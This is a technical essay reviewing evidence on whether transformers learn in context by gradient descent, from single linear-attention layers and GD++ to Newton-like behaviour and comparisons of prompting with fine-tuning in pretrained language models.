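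Training may not find the solution with the lowest loss. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, proves that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to the same preconditioned solution even though the loss surface is not convex. But the proof assumes that the starting weights are small enough and already have zeros wherever the final solution needs them, and it leaves other starting points open. Their layer also merges the key and query matrices into one. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), later work found that keeping the two separate can markedly change the course of training. In their experiments, however, von Oswald and colleagues used separate matrices and small random starting weights, and training still arrived at the construction.

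The trained weights fix the preconditioner, so it does not adapt to the prompt. If every input at test time is twice as large as in training, the average of $y_i x_i$ becomes four times as large, but the layer still multiplies it by the old $\Gamma^{-1}$. For long prompts, its prediction is about four times too big. Zhang and colleagues showed that a single linear layer remains brittle in this way even after training on prompts with many different covariances, while larger nonlinear transformers are less brittle. They also showed that the layer keeps some error even with unlimited examples at test time, because $\Gamma$ still contains the correction for the shorter prompts used in training.

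This brittleness is consistent with the comparison to gradient descent, because gradient descent with a step size and preconditioner fixed in advance would give the same wrong answers. It also shows that the trained layer applies a fixed update rule to every prompt without checking whether the result has lowered the loss.

### The same formula from other losses

After a single gradient step from zero, it is unclear which loss the layer is descending. The prediction $\eta \sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$ is a sum of labels weighted by how similar each input is to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues note that statisticians would recognize this as kernel smoothing, which estimates an unknown value from the values of similar cases and needs no gradient. They consider this interpretation too limited because it is based on only one layer.

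The formula also follows from the loss $-\sum_i y_i\, w^\top x_i$, which rewards agreement between labels and predictions. Its gradient doesn't depend on the current weight, so every step in the worked example would add 0.8. The first step is the same under squared error, but the second adds only 0.4, because squared error then uses the residuals 1.2 and 1.4.

*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) describes another case in classification, where the label is one of several categories. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the correct category a low probability. At a weight of zero, the model gives each of the $C$ categories a probability of $1/C$, so the residual for each category is its label, 1 or 0, minus $1/C$. The $1/C$ term shifts every category's score by the same amount, which doesn't change the output of the final softmax. The remaining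 term is again the sum of labels multiplied by dot products. The attention layer can therefore be taking a step on squared error or on cross-entropy, depending on how its output is processed afterwards.

### Softmax attention and exact solutions

The match is looser in standard transformers, which use softmax. In the regression experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax head could not match the loss of one gradient step. Two heads came much closer but still had difficulty. They attribute this to softmax turning a small score $s$ into something proportional to $1 + s$, where the 1 adds an unwanted offset. A second head can subtract the offset, and the trained weights showed roughly this cancellation. Adding layer normalization, which rescales each token and is also standard in transformers, worsened the match too.

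*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that softmax attention behaves more like linear attention as prompts grow. The paper uses this result to compare how the two train on in-context regression.

Dragutinović and colleagues instead looked for an algorithm that unmodified softmax attention matches. If all inputs have length one, a softmax layer takes one step of kernel gradient descent, which fits a linear model to transformed inputs. The transformation they use makes the similarity between inputs fall quickly with distance. They trained linear and softmax layers to classify points on a sphere and compared each with its predicted algorithm, using the same measures of agreement as the 2022 work. Both kinds of layer appeared to use the predicted solutions, and softmax did better on the harder tasks.

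Their softmax result describes a gradient step only in a loose sense, however. The step size depends on the query and is smaller when many examples lie near it. In ordinary gradient descent, the same updated model handles every query, while this layer in effect takes a different step for each one.

Training can also produce a solution other than gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) constructs a transformer in which linear attention and layer normalization together approximate the least-squares answer directly. Hagiwara then trained a transformer to output the least-squares estimate, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and found that it mainly used this direct solution. This is only one experiment on a very simple regression task, but it means that a network built largely from the same parts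 can solve regression without taking gradient steps.

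## Which algorithm deeper networks run

For a single linear attention layer, researchers could compare the trained weights with those of a constructed gradient step and see that they match. Deeper networks have many more weights, and their layers affect one another, so most of the evidence about them is less direct. Researchers have interpreted it as evidence of a variant of gradient descent, of plain least squares, and of Newton's method, which converges much faster than gradient descent.

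### The same predictions from different algorithms

The earlier problem had two examples, $x = 1$ with label 2 and $x = 2$ with label 3, and a query of $x = 3$. Gradient descent on the summed loss with a step size of 0.1 predicted 2.4, then 3.6, then 4.2, approaching the least-squares answer of 4.8.

A different algorithm starts from the formula for that answer, which is $8 \cdot \tfrac{3}{5}$. The 8 is the sum of inputs times labels, the 5 is the sum of squared inputs, and the 3 is the query. Linear attention can't divide, but it can approximate $z = \tfrac{3}{5}$ by repeated correction:

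$$z \leftarrow z + 0.1\,(3 - 5z).$$

$z$ starts at zero and goes to 0.3, 0.45 and then 0.525. Multiplying these values by 8 gives 2.4, 3.6 and 4.2, the same predictions as gradient descent. The predictions match at every step and for every query. But this algorithm adjusts only the query's input, uses the labels once at the end, and never compares a prediction with a label.

On the same problem, Newton's method improves an estimate $m$ of $\tfrac{1}{5}$ with the rule $m \leftarrow 2m - 5m^2$. Starting from 0.1, the estimate goes to 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.199. The prediction is $24m$.

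| Round | Gradient descent | Adjusting the query | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.78 |

The four predictions from Newton's method match those gradient descent makes after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. Someone who saw only a final prediction of 4.5 could not tell which method produced it. Someone who saw the prediction after every round could identify Newton's method by its speed, but could not distinguish gradient descent from the method that adjusts the query.

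The difference matters for the middle reading of "explicitly represented" in the 2019 definition. Gradient descent satisfies that reading because it stores and uses residuals, but the method that adjusts the query has no label residuals.

### Ranking the evidence

Equal loss is weak evidence that two systems run the same algorithm, because systems with the same loss can make different predictions. For example, a predictor that is always 1 too high has the same squared error as one that is always 1 too low, but their predictions differ by 2 on every input.

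Equal predictions are better evidence, but they still concern only the model's outputs. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) measured the average squared difference between a transformer's predictions and those of textbook methods. They say that it measures agreement "regardless of the algorithm used to compute this output".

If both predictors are linear in the query and have no constant offset, equal sensitivities on a prompt guarantee equal predictions for every query. Comparing sensitivities therefore tests the input-output function more thoroughly, but it doesn't show which steps the model uses to compute it. Behavioral comparisons become more informative when the prompts differ from those used in training, or when researchers pick prompts on which the candidate algorithms disagree.

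Researchers often study a network's internal computation with probes, which are small models, usually linear, trained to predict some quantity from the network's activations. If a probe can recover a quantity that gradient descent needs, that is evidence that the network runs gradient descent. But the activations may contain the quantity without any later layer using it, and other algorithms may need the same quantity. A powerful probe may also do part of the computation itself.

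Causal interventions deal with the first of these problems. Researchers change or remove an activation, or a connection between two parts of the network, and measure how the output changes. A large effect shows that the network uses that activation or connection.

A match between weights is the strongest evidence, since the weights determine what the network does with every input. But even for the single linear layer, the match did not establish which loss the gradient step corresponded to.

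### Gradient descent with a curvature correction

If one layer takes one gradient step, two layers should take two steps. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a looped network, which applies the same linear attention layer twice. The trained network predicted better than two steps of plain gradient descent with a tuned step size. Its sensitivities resembled those of gradient descent early in training but later diverged. A network with five separate layers also predicted better than five steps of plain gradient descent.

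They found that a modified method, which they named GD++, fits much better. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step by editing the labels, as before, and also changes the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs and $\gamma$ is a small number. The query's input changes in the same way. A single attention head can do both jobs at once. In the constructed weights, the value matrix keeps the input instead of erasing it, and the projection multiplies it by $-\gamma$.

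The change helps when input variances are unequal, which gives the loss more curvature in some directions than in others. Suppose the two example inputs are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The summed loss then has curvature 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error by $1 - 4\eta$ in the first direction and $1 - \eta$ in the second. An $\eta$ large enough to remove most of the error in the second direction overshoots in the first. The best compromise is $\eta = 0.4$, which leaves 60 percent of the error in both directions.

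The input change with $\gamma = \tfrac{1}{7}$ turns the inputs into $(\tfrac{6}{7}, 0)$ and $(0, \tfrac{6}{7})$. Both curvatures are then $\tfrac{36}{49}$, so a next step of size $\tfrac{49}{36}$ removes all of the error. The trained weights fix one $\gamma$ for all prompts, so on real prompts the input change can at most make the curvatures more even on average.

With one $\gamma$ and one step size, GD++ reproduced the looped network's loss and sensitivities almost exactly, on ordinary prompts and on prompts with larger inputs than in training. Von Oswald and colleagues then averaged the trained weights with the GD++ weights, as they had done for the single layer, and the averaged network still worked. They got the same results when they looped a layer ten times.

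The five-layer network needed a separate step size and $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in all. The sensitivities then matched almost perfectly, but in most runs averaging the weights made the loss worse. Von Oswald and colleagues think this happened because one layer can compensate for a rescaling in another, which their simple correction did not undo. The match also became worse on prompts far outside the training range. For a twelve-layer network with four heads per layer and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the nonlinear part of a standard transformer block), they report behavior that closely resembles that of GD++, and they hypothesize that such networks approximate GD++.

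### Was the variant fitted after the fact?

Von Oswald and colleagues introduced GD++ when plain gradient descent did not fit deeper networks, and it has free parameters that plain gradient descent lacks. A skeptic can reasonably suspect that, with enough free parameters, some variant of gradient descent would fit almost anything. If the correction GD++ adds is so useful, it also seems odd that it appears in two-layer networks but not in one-layer ones.

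The prediction comes from the query's label slot, so changing the inputs affects it only if a later layer uses the changed inputs. A one-layer network has no later layer, so the change can't affect its prediction.

GD++ uses two free parameters to describe a layer's two combined matrices, which contain 242 numbers when each example has ten input numbers and one label. Von Oswald and colleagues trained these two parameters on the same prediction task as the transformer, with the same setup, rather than adjusting them to imitate it, so nothing in the procedure forced the sensitivities to agree.

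The weights are even better evidence. Plots of a layer trained in a loop of three show the single-layer construction plus an extra diagonal of roughly equal entries where GD++ puts $\gamma$. Von Oswald and colleagues read $\gamma$ off looped two-layer networks trained with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples per prompt, and got 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029. $\gamma$ should fall as the number of examples rises, because more examples increase the total curvature. The values are also only slightly below the best ones calculated separately from the curvatures of 10,000 tasks. In all four cases the highest curvature stayed below $1/\gamma$, the point at which the input change would remove a direction entirely.

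The suspicion is therefore wrong about the looped networks. It is more plausible for the five-layer network, where the evidence is behavioral and the comparison of weights mostly failed, and still more plausible for the twelve-layer network. The skeptic is also right that none of these multi-layer networks runs plain gradient descent.

### Networks trained to predict the next token

Regression training rewards a network almost directly for learning from examples, so it is less surprising that the network does. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023, revised 2024), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues instead trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. In the simplest version, each item is a state $s_t$, which is a list of numbers, and the next state is $W^* s_t$ plus some noise. Every sequence has its own random matrix $W^*$,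 so the network has to infer it from the sequence so far. A harder version shows the network only part of each state, and another uses a nonlinear rule to generate the sequence.

They hypothesized that the network fits a matrix $\Phi$ to the sequence by lowering

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2 ,$$

and then predicts $\Phi s_t$. For this, each item has to serve as a label for the item before it, and the two must end up in the same token.

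Training did produce such a joining step. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network with seven softmax attention layers on sequences with one item per token. At position 50, a linear probe on the first layer's output could recover item 49 almost perfectly, and older items much less well. When the network saw only part of each state, the probe could recover items 46 to 49, which fits their calculation that it takes several observations to make up for the missing part. Average attention scores in the first layer were high for the current and previous token and close to zero elsewhere. For the nonlinear sequences, a linear probe could also recover the hidden state from features that early layers developed. These results are good evidence about how the network prepares its data, but many algorithms could use data in that form.

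#### What the later layers do

A single linear attention layer, given tokens that were already joined, again learned one gradient step almost exactly. Only its step size and its starting guess for $\Phi$ were left to tune.

More layers bring a complication. In these networks a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the residual at position 5 belongs to a model fitted to the first few items, while position 50 needs residuals for its own model. Simply stacking gradient steps therefore gives a biased procedure, which von Oswald and colleagues expected to be slower than ordinary gradient descent. They proposed another algorithm, in which a series of layers approximates

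$$\left(S_{t-1} S_{t-1}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\right)^{-1} s_t ,$$

where $S_{t-1}$ holds the earlier items and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large entries in $\Phi$. One gradient step on this preconditioned input then gives the penalized least-squares prediction.

This is the same method as the one in the table that adjusts the query, except for the penalty and a term that speeds up convergence. Nearly all of its steps solve a set of equations about the inputs without using prediction errors. Therefore, $k$ steps of the proposed algorithm are not $k$ gradient steps on $L_t$, although the result minimizes $L_t$ with enough steps.

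Von Oswald and colleagues began by examining the weights of a trained six-layer linear network to find out what it did. The weights mostly formed blocks with a single value repeated along the diagonal. The researchers kept only the average value of each block, which reduced the description of each attention head from 3,200 numbers to 16. The compressed network reached nearly the same loss as the original, and averaging the two networks' weights barely hurt performance.

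This is the study's strongest evidence, but it also complicates the main claim. Von Oswald and colleagues call the compressed formula convoluted, hard to interpret as mesa-optimization, and hard to connect exactly with their proposed algorithm. A short description of the weights shows that the network applies some compact rule, but not that the rule is the algorithm they proposed.

Von Oswald and colleagues used probes on each layer's output to investigate which algorithm deeper networks run. They used one set to recover the next item in the sequence, the network's prediction target, and another to recover the preconditioned input. Both sets did better in later layers and when more of the sequence was available. The researchers conclude that the network runs a hybrid algorithm that lowers $L_t$ from layer to layer while also evening out its curvature.

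Nearly any network whose predictions improve gradually would produce the first result, though it does count against the pure form of the proposed algorithm, in which the targets aren't used until the last layer. Success with the preconditioned input is more specific, because a network that only averaged similar cases wouldn't need it. But GD++ moves its inputs in the same direction, and Newton's method also approximates an inverse of this kind, so the probe can't distinguish the two.

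#### Full transformers and a shared mistake

Most of these findings carried over to full transformers with softmax, MLPs and layer normalization. On the simplest sequences, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell with sequence length almost exactly as the errors of the proposed algorithm did when run for three and seven steps. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned the algorithm's settings for the best predictions, so the match does not come from fitting the algorithm to the transformer. However, it is a match in loss, which is the weakest kind. On the harder sequences, they also had to give the algorithm suitable features, such as enough past observations or the nonlinear features that had generated the data.

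They also replaced softmax layers, one at a time, with linear layers trained to give the same outputs. When the items had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first barely reduced the network's performance, so the later layers hardly depend on the special properties of softmax. The first layer could not be linear, which makes sense if it copies a neighboring token. The result for the later layers counts against a rival explanation, in which the network looks up the most similar past item and repeats what followed, because that method needs softmax to pick out single items. The lookup method also becomes much less accurate as the number of dimensions grows, while least squares loses little accuracy.

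Perhaps the most telling behavioral result is a mistake made by the trained sequence predictors. Von Oswald and colleagues gave them a regression problem with inputs and labels as alternating tokens. A network that joins every pair of neighbors will correctly pair $x_1$ with $y_1$, but will also pair $y_1$ with $x_2$, which is meaningless. Its error should then rise briefly before it falls. The transformers' error followed this pattern, as did that of ordinary least squares when given the same spurious pairs. Two systems are less likely to share an odd mistake by coincidence than a correct answer. However, the mistake comes from how the network pairs the data, so any method of solving least squares would produce it from the same pairs.

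### Least squares and Newton's method

Akyürek and colleagues studied regression with standard transformers. They chose problems with too few examples to determine the regression weights, so different learning methods would give different predictions. Their main network had 16 layers and trained on prompts of 40 examples. With noiseless labels and eight numbers per input, its predictions closely matched those of least squares. They matched much less well with nearest neighbors, ridge regression, one step of gradient descent, or one pass of gradient descent with a step for each example.

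The poor fit of a single step is weak evidence against gradient descent, since a 16-layer network would be expected to take more than one step, and many steps lead to least squares. Their finding that the best-fitting method changed with the network's depth and the noise in the labels is more important. Large networks came close to the best possible statistical estimate for the data. If the algorithm depends on depth and noise, it can't be true in general that transformers run gradient descent, even on linear regression.

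Akyürek and colleagues also found that probes could recover the regression weight vector from the later layers, along with moment matrices, which are sums of products of the data such as $X^\top X$. An explicit weight vector would be notable because the single-layer construction never stores one. But the probes were nonlinear, so they may have computed part of the result themselves, and Akyürek and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A weight vector also wouldn't show which algorithm the network runs, since least squares, gradient descent and Newton's method all produce one.

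Their proofs show that, with suitable weights, a fixed number of layers can take one gradient step or, without using a gradient, update a ridge regression solution to include one more example. The 2022 paper on gradient descent objected that training might not find such weights. The same caution applies to the proof in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) that two layers of linear attention suffice for one Newton step towards the inverse of a matrix.

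Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, tested whether trained networks run Newton's method by comparing convergence speeds. For each layer of a softmax transformer, they trained a new linear readout to turn the layer's output into a prediction. They then found how many iterations of Newton's method, and how many of gradient descent, gave the errors and implied weights most similar to that layer's.

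The version of Newton's method they used improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$:

$$M \leftarrow 2M - M S M .$$

Each middle layer made about as much progress as three of these iterations. In the small example above, each iteration doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps, so three would multiply it by eight. Fu and colleagues found that some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

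They also used problems with very uneven curvature. The number of steps gradient descent needs grows in proportion to the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest, while for Newton's method it grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. If the ratio is 100 and the error has to shrink a thousandfold, gradient descent needs roughly 700 steps and Newton's method about ten, ignoring constant factors. The transformers were hardly slower on such problems. This is the right kind of behavioral test because the two candidate algorithms give different results on these prompts, and the hypothesis that the transformers run plain gradient descent fails it.

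These results don't show that the networks run Newton's method. Fu and colleagues compared errors, implied weights and speed, but did not match the trained weights to a Newton construction or intervene on the network. They proved that a transformer can do one Newton iteration per layer, but each trained layer made three iterations' worth of progress, so the trained networks can't be following that construction step for step. The new readouts also show only what a linear map can extract from a layer, which may differ from what the next layer uses.

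GD++ and Newton's method are also more similar than their names suggest. According to the 2022 paper, the input change in GD++ resembles the first terms of a series for the inverse of $XX^\top$, and Newton's method also approximates an inverse. Fu and colleagues report in a footnote that Vladymyrov and co-authors later found that a variant of gradient descent can reach Newton-like speed by approximating the inverse implicitly. Calling such a method improved gradient descent or approximate Newton is partly a matter of taste.

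### Tracing circuits by intervention

None of the regression studies traced a deep network's algorithm by intervention. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) did so for a different task in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. Each sequence came from one of $K$ fixed ten-state chains.

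A network can do well on this task in several ways. It can count how often each state has followed the current one in the sequence so far, which also works for chains it has never seen. Or it can recognize which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and apply transition probabilities stored in its weights. Cruder versions of both methods use only how often each state occurs.

Gibson and colleagues found all four strategies in the networks' behavior. They then traced the connections responsible by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring the change in the prediction. Each strategy had its own sparse circuit. With minor changes, networks restricted to these circuits kept much of their performance.

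The strategy depended on the number of chains and the length of training. With few chains, the network eventually recognized them. With more, it switched abruptly to counting, and with an intermediate number it counted first and later switched to recognition. In a simplified model, the kind of circuit used for recognition can in principle learn to generalize as well as the counting circuit, so two different mechanisms could give the same optimal predictions.

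Markov chains are not regression problems, so these circuits are not direct evidence of whether regression networks use gradient descent. But the study weakens any inference from one trained transformer to another with the same architecture. Both main strategies are in-context learning in the usual sense, and neither resembles a series of gradient steps.

### What does not depend on gradient descent

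The 2019 definition does not require gradient descent. Newton's method is also an optimization method that improves an estimate step by step, so a network would not fail the definition just because it ran Newton's method instead.

Several findings hold whichever algorithm the deeper networks run. The networks build a new predictor for each prompt. On linear problems, the deeper ones gradually come close to the least-squares or ridge prediction over many layers. They also correct for uneven curvature, which requires information about the inputs as a whole. The finding that sequence predictors join neighboring items holds too, because it concerns how the networks prepare the data rather than how they fit it.

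The most doubtful claim is that the layers store residuals and use them to reduce a squared error. The weights of the single-layer and looped linear networks show that the label slots hold residuals, but there is no such evidence for the deeper softmax networks. Those networks could reach the same predictions by working on the inputs, as the second method in the table does, or by improving an estimate of an inverse matrix. In either case, the network would not need to represent the error on an example until the prediction is nearly finished.

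## Whether pretrained language models do the same

Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text instead of regression problems or synthetic sequences. If they too use in-context gradient descent, the dispute over the 2019 definition extends to systems people use every day.

To do the same, a pretrained language model would have to hold a smaller inner model in its activations, like the linear predictor in the regression networks. Its layers would have to change this inner model to lower some loss on the prompt's examples, and its answer would have to depend on the changed version. A skeptical forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, raises the questions of which models GPT trains, on which losses, how activations represent them, and whether this happens for every prompt. In the comments on the 2022 work, von Oswald wrote that he was still looking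 for a way to test the idea in pretrained models.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish the claim that a transformer with suitable weights can perform gradient descent on a given task from the claim that pretraining on text produces such weights. The proofs and the regression experiments support only the first claim.

### Rewriting attention as a weight update

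Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the claim about real language models. They start from an ordinary linear layer with weights $W_0$ that gradient descent has trained on inputs $x_i'$. Each input adds to the weights the product of an error signal $e_i$ and the input itself, so the trained layer's output for a new input $x$ is

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i'^\top\Big)x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i'^\top x).$$

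The last sum is linear self-attention, with the error signals as values, the old inputs as keys and the new input as the query.

Dai and colleagues then run this backwards. They drop the softmax from a language model's attention head and separate the contribution of the example tokens $x_i'$ from the rest:

$$W_{\text{ZSL}}\,q + \sum_i (W_V x_i')(W_K x_i')^\top q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q .$$

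Here $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ gives the head's output when the prompt contains no examples. Including examples has the same effect as adding $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ to $W_{\text{ZSL}}$. Dai and colleagues call the values $W_V x_i'$ "meta-gradients", by analogy with the error signals. They describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means further training of the model's weights.

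The weak point of the argument is the analogy between $e_i$ and $W_V x_i'$. In the trained layer, $e_i$ is an error signal because gradient descent computed it from a loss. The attention head computes $W_V x_i'$ by multiplying a token by a matrix, and the algebra works for any matrix, so it doesn't show that the product is an error signal.

In the earlier regression problem, the inputs are 1 and 2 and the labels are 2 and 3. If the values are the labels, the sum of values times keys is again 8, the direction of the first gradient step on squared error. If the values are 7 and −4 instead, the sum is −1. The layer's output is still that of a layer with an updated weight, but with a step size of 0.1 this update raises the squared error from 6.5 to about 7.3. The rewriting works in both cases, so it can't show that the layer is reducing squared error or any other particular loss.

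Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a more general rewriting that keeps the softmax. They consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a query on its own, and $a + \delta$ the output when the prompt also contains some context. The MLP gives the same result without the context if its weights change by

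$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2},$$

because then $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \delta)$. In one dimension, if $W = 2$ and the context raises the attention output from 1 to 1.5, a weight of 3 would give the same result without the context. The matrix $\Delta W$ has rank one, meaning that it is the product of one column and one row, and it is the smallest change that works. It is different for each query.

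Dherin and colleagues caution that the weight change belongs to an equivalent computation that is "never performed on the hardware". The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, and it also holds when recurrent layers replace attention.

Adding the context one token at a time produces a sequence of weight changes, which the paper describes as gradient descent with a new loss at every step. The paper notes in a remark that any sequence of weight changes can be written this way. If step $i$ adds $G_i$ to the weights, it is a gradient step of size $h$ on the loss $-\operatorname{trace}(G_i^\top W)/h$. For example, if a single weight rises by 5 and then falls by 3, those changes are gradient steps of size 1 on the losses $-5w$ and $3w$. Neither loss has a minimum, and each is derived from the change it is meant to explain. This is a special case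 of the point that any program maximizes some function.

Dherin and colleagues argue that the specific pattern of the changes could still be informative. In transformers trained on linear regression, they found that the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning and lowered the test loss in a similar way. This is evidence of an objective related to the task, but it again comes from regression networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory but leaves models trained on language to future work.

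### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

In addition to their algebraic argument, Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. They either put up to 32 examples in a model's prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples. To keep the comparison close, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt.

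| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning's corrections that the prompt also produced | 85.6% | 89.4% | None given |
| Similarity of changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

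The corrections are test items that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. The two similarities are cosines, which are 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

An accurate method can reach these high percentages without resembling fine-tuning. On SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, the smaller model was right 70.5 percent of the time without examples, 73.9 percent after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent with examples in the prompt. The large gap between the last two figures is a reason to doubt that the two procedures are the same. The other scores are above their baselines but mostly low.

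As further support, Dai and colleagues added momentum, a standard improvement to gradient descent, to the attention layers of a new model. Its average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. They point out that the change strengthens attention's bias towards recent tokens, which could explain the gain without gradient descent.

#### Untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurements in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* with a better baseline. They compared the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model with an untrained version that had random weights. A network with random weights can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows between prompting and fine-tuning must have some other cause. They also corrected two of the measures to compare only the changes that prompting and fine-tuning produce.

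| Dataset | Attention output, trained | Attention output, untrained | Attention weights, trained | Attention weights, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

On average, the untrained model does as well as the trained one on attention outputs. The results for attention weights are more mixed, with the trained model clearly ahead on SST5 and somewhat ahead on two other datasets. The untrained baseline therefore removes most of the support that the attention outputs provided, but only part of the support from the attention weights.

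Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the original output measure, which scaled each output vector to length one before subtracting the zero-shot output. Suppose prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors to the same output $z$, each $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$. Both results are then twice as long as $z$. After scaling and subtraction, both differences contain the same multiple of $z$, so their cosine similarity is 0.25, which is higher than the averages Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

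The structure of the two processes also gives reason for doubt, because the examples' effect on a layer during a forward pass can depend only on earlier layers, while a layer's gradient in fine-tuning also depends on later ones. Deutch and colleagues designed a variant of fine-tuning that updates each layer separately, using a prediction read directly from that layer's output. It raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167 and that of attention weights from 0.267 to 0.336. These scores are still low, and the researchers could not rule out that side effects, such as the variant's larger updates, contributed to the increase.

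#### Order and output

Shen and colleagues criticized both the regression work and the claim about language models. The regression transformers were trained on the same kind of task that researchers later tested them on, always in the same format. Text contains no such steady supply of labeled examples, which is a good reason not to generalize from the regression transformers to language models.

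Their objections to the constructed weights are less convincing. They argue that at the size of LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices are much less sparse. But rotating the token coordinates would fill the constructed matrices with nonzero numbers without changing what the layer computes.

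Another argument is that in-context learning is more sensitive to the order of the examples than gradient descent is. Full-batch gradient descent sums the gradients from all examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning with gradient descent or with two variants that process the examples in small batches. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed the same pattern.

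Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent becomes sensitive to order if it takes the examples one at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' comparison. The small-batch tests only partly answer this, because Shen and colleagues measured sensitivity to order after 20 or more passes through the examples, and it fell as training went on, whereas Dai and colleagues made a single pass. In a language model, a token can also draw only on earlier tokens, so even a stack of exact gradient steps would depend on the order. The order-sensitivity result therefore rules out full-batch gradient descent but not every sequential version.

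Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of prompted and fine-tuned models on four datasets, with one to eight examples. They fine-tuned either all of LLaMA-7B or only the value matrix of one layer, where the 2022 construction would place the inner model. The prompted and fine-tuned models differed in accuracy and in their ten most probable next tokens. Two prompts with the same examples in a different order agreed with each other better than either did with a fine-tuned model. But models fine-tuned with different step sizes and for different lengths of time also mostly had little overlap with one another, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether a prompted model is using gradient descent.

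Both critiques mainly concern gradient descent on the language model's own weights. Deutch and colleagues stress that this differs from the procedure in the regression networks, where the gradient is that of a small linear predictor and has a simple formula. Shen and colleagues also ran single-layer tests, which come closer to the inner-model idea, but they could not search all possible sets of weights, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

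### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) looked for signs of particular learning methods in pretrained models. They compared GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat with two simple classifiers on six datasets, giving the models and classifiers the same examples for each test item. The classifiers were logistic regression, which gradient descent can train, and nearest neighbors, which takes a vote among the most similar examples.

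When the examples were relevant to the test item, the language models mostly gave the same labels as the classifiers, agreeing slightly more with nearest neighbors. On SST2 with ten examples, however, the classifiers reached 72 and 73 percent accuracy, while the language models reached 90 to 93 percent. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that the language models rely on what they learned in pretraining when the examples are of little help.

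The slight preference for nearest neighbors is weak evidence against gradient descent. Narnoli and Surdeanu picked the examples for their similarity to the test item, and they note that a more complex gradient-based classifier might give different results. A single gradient step from zero also adds up labels weighted by similarity, so it can look like a vote among neighbors.

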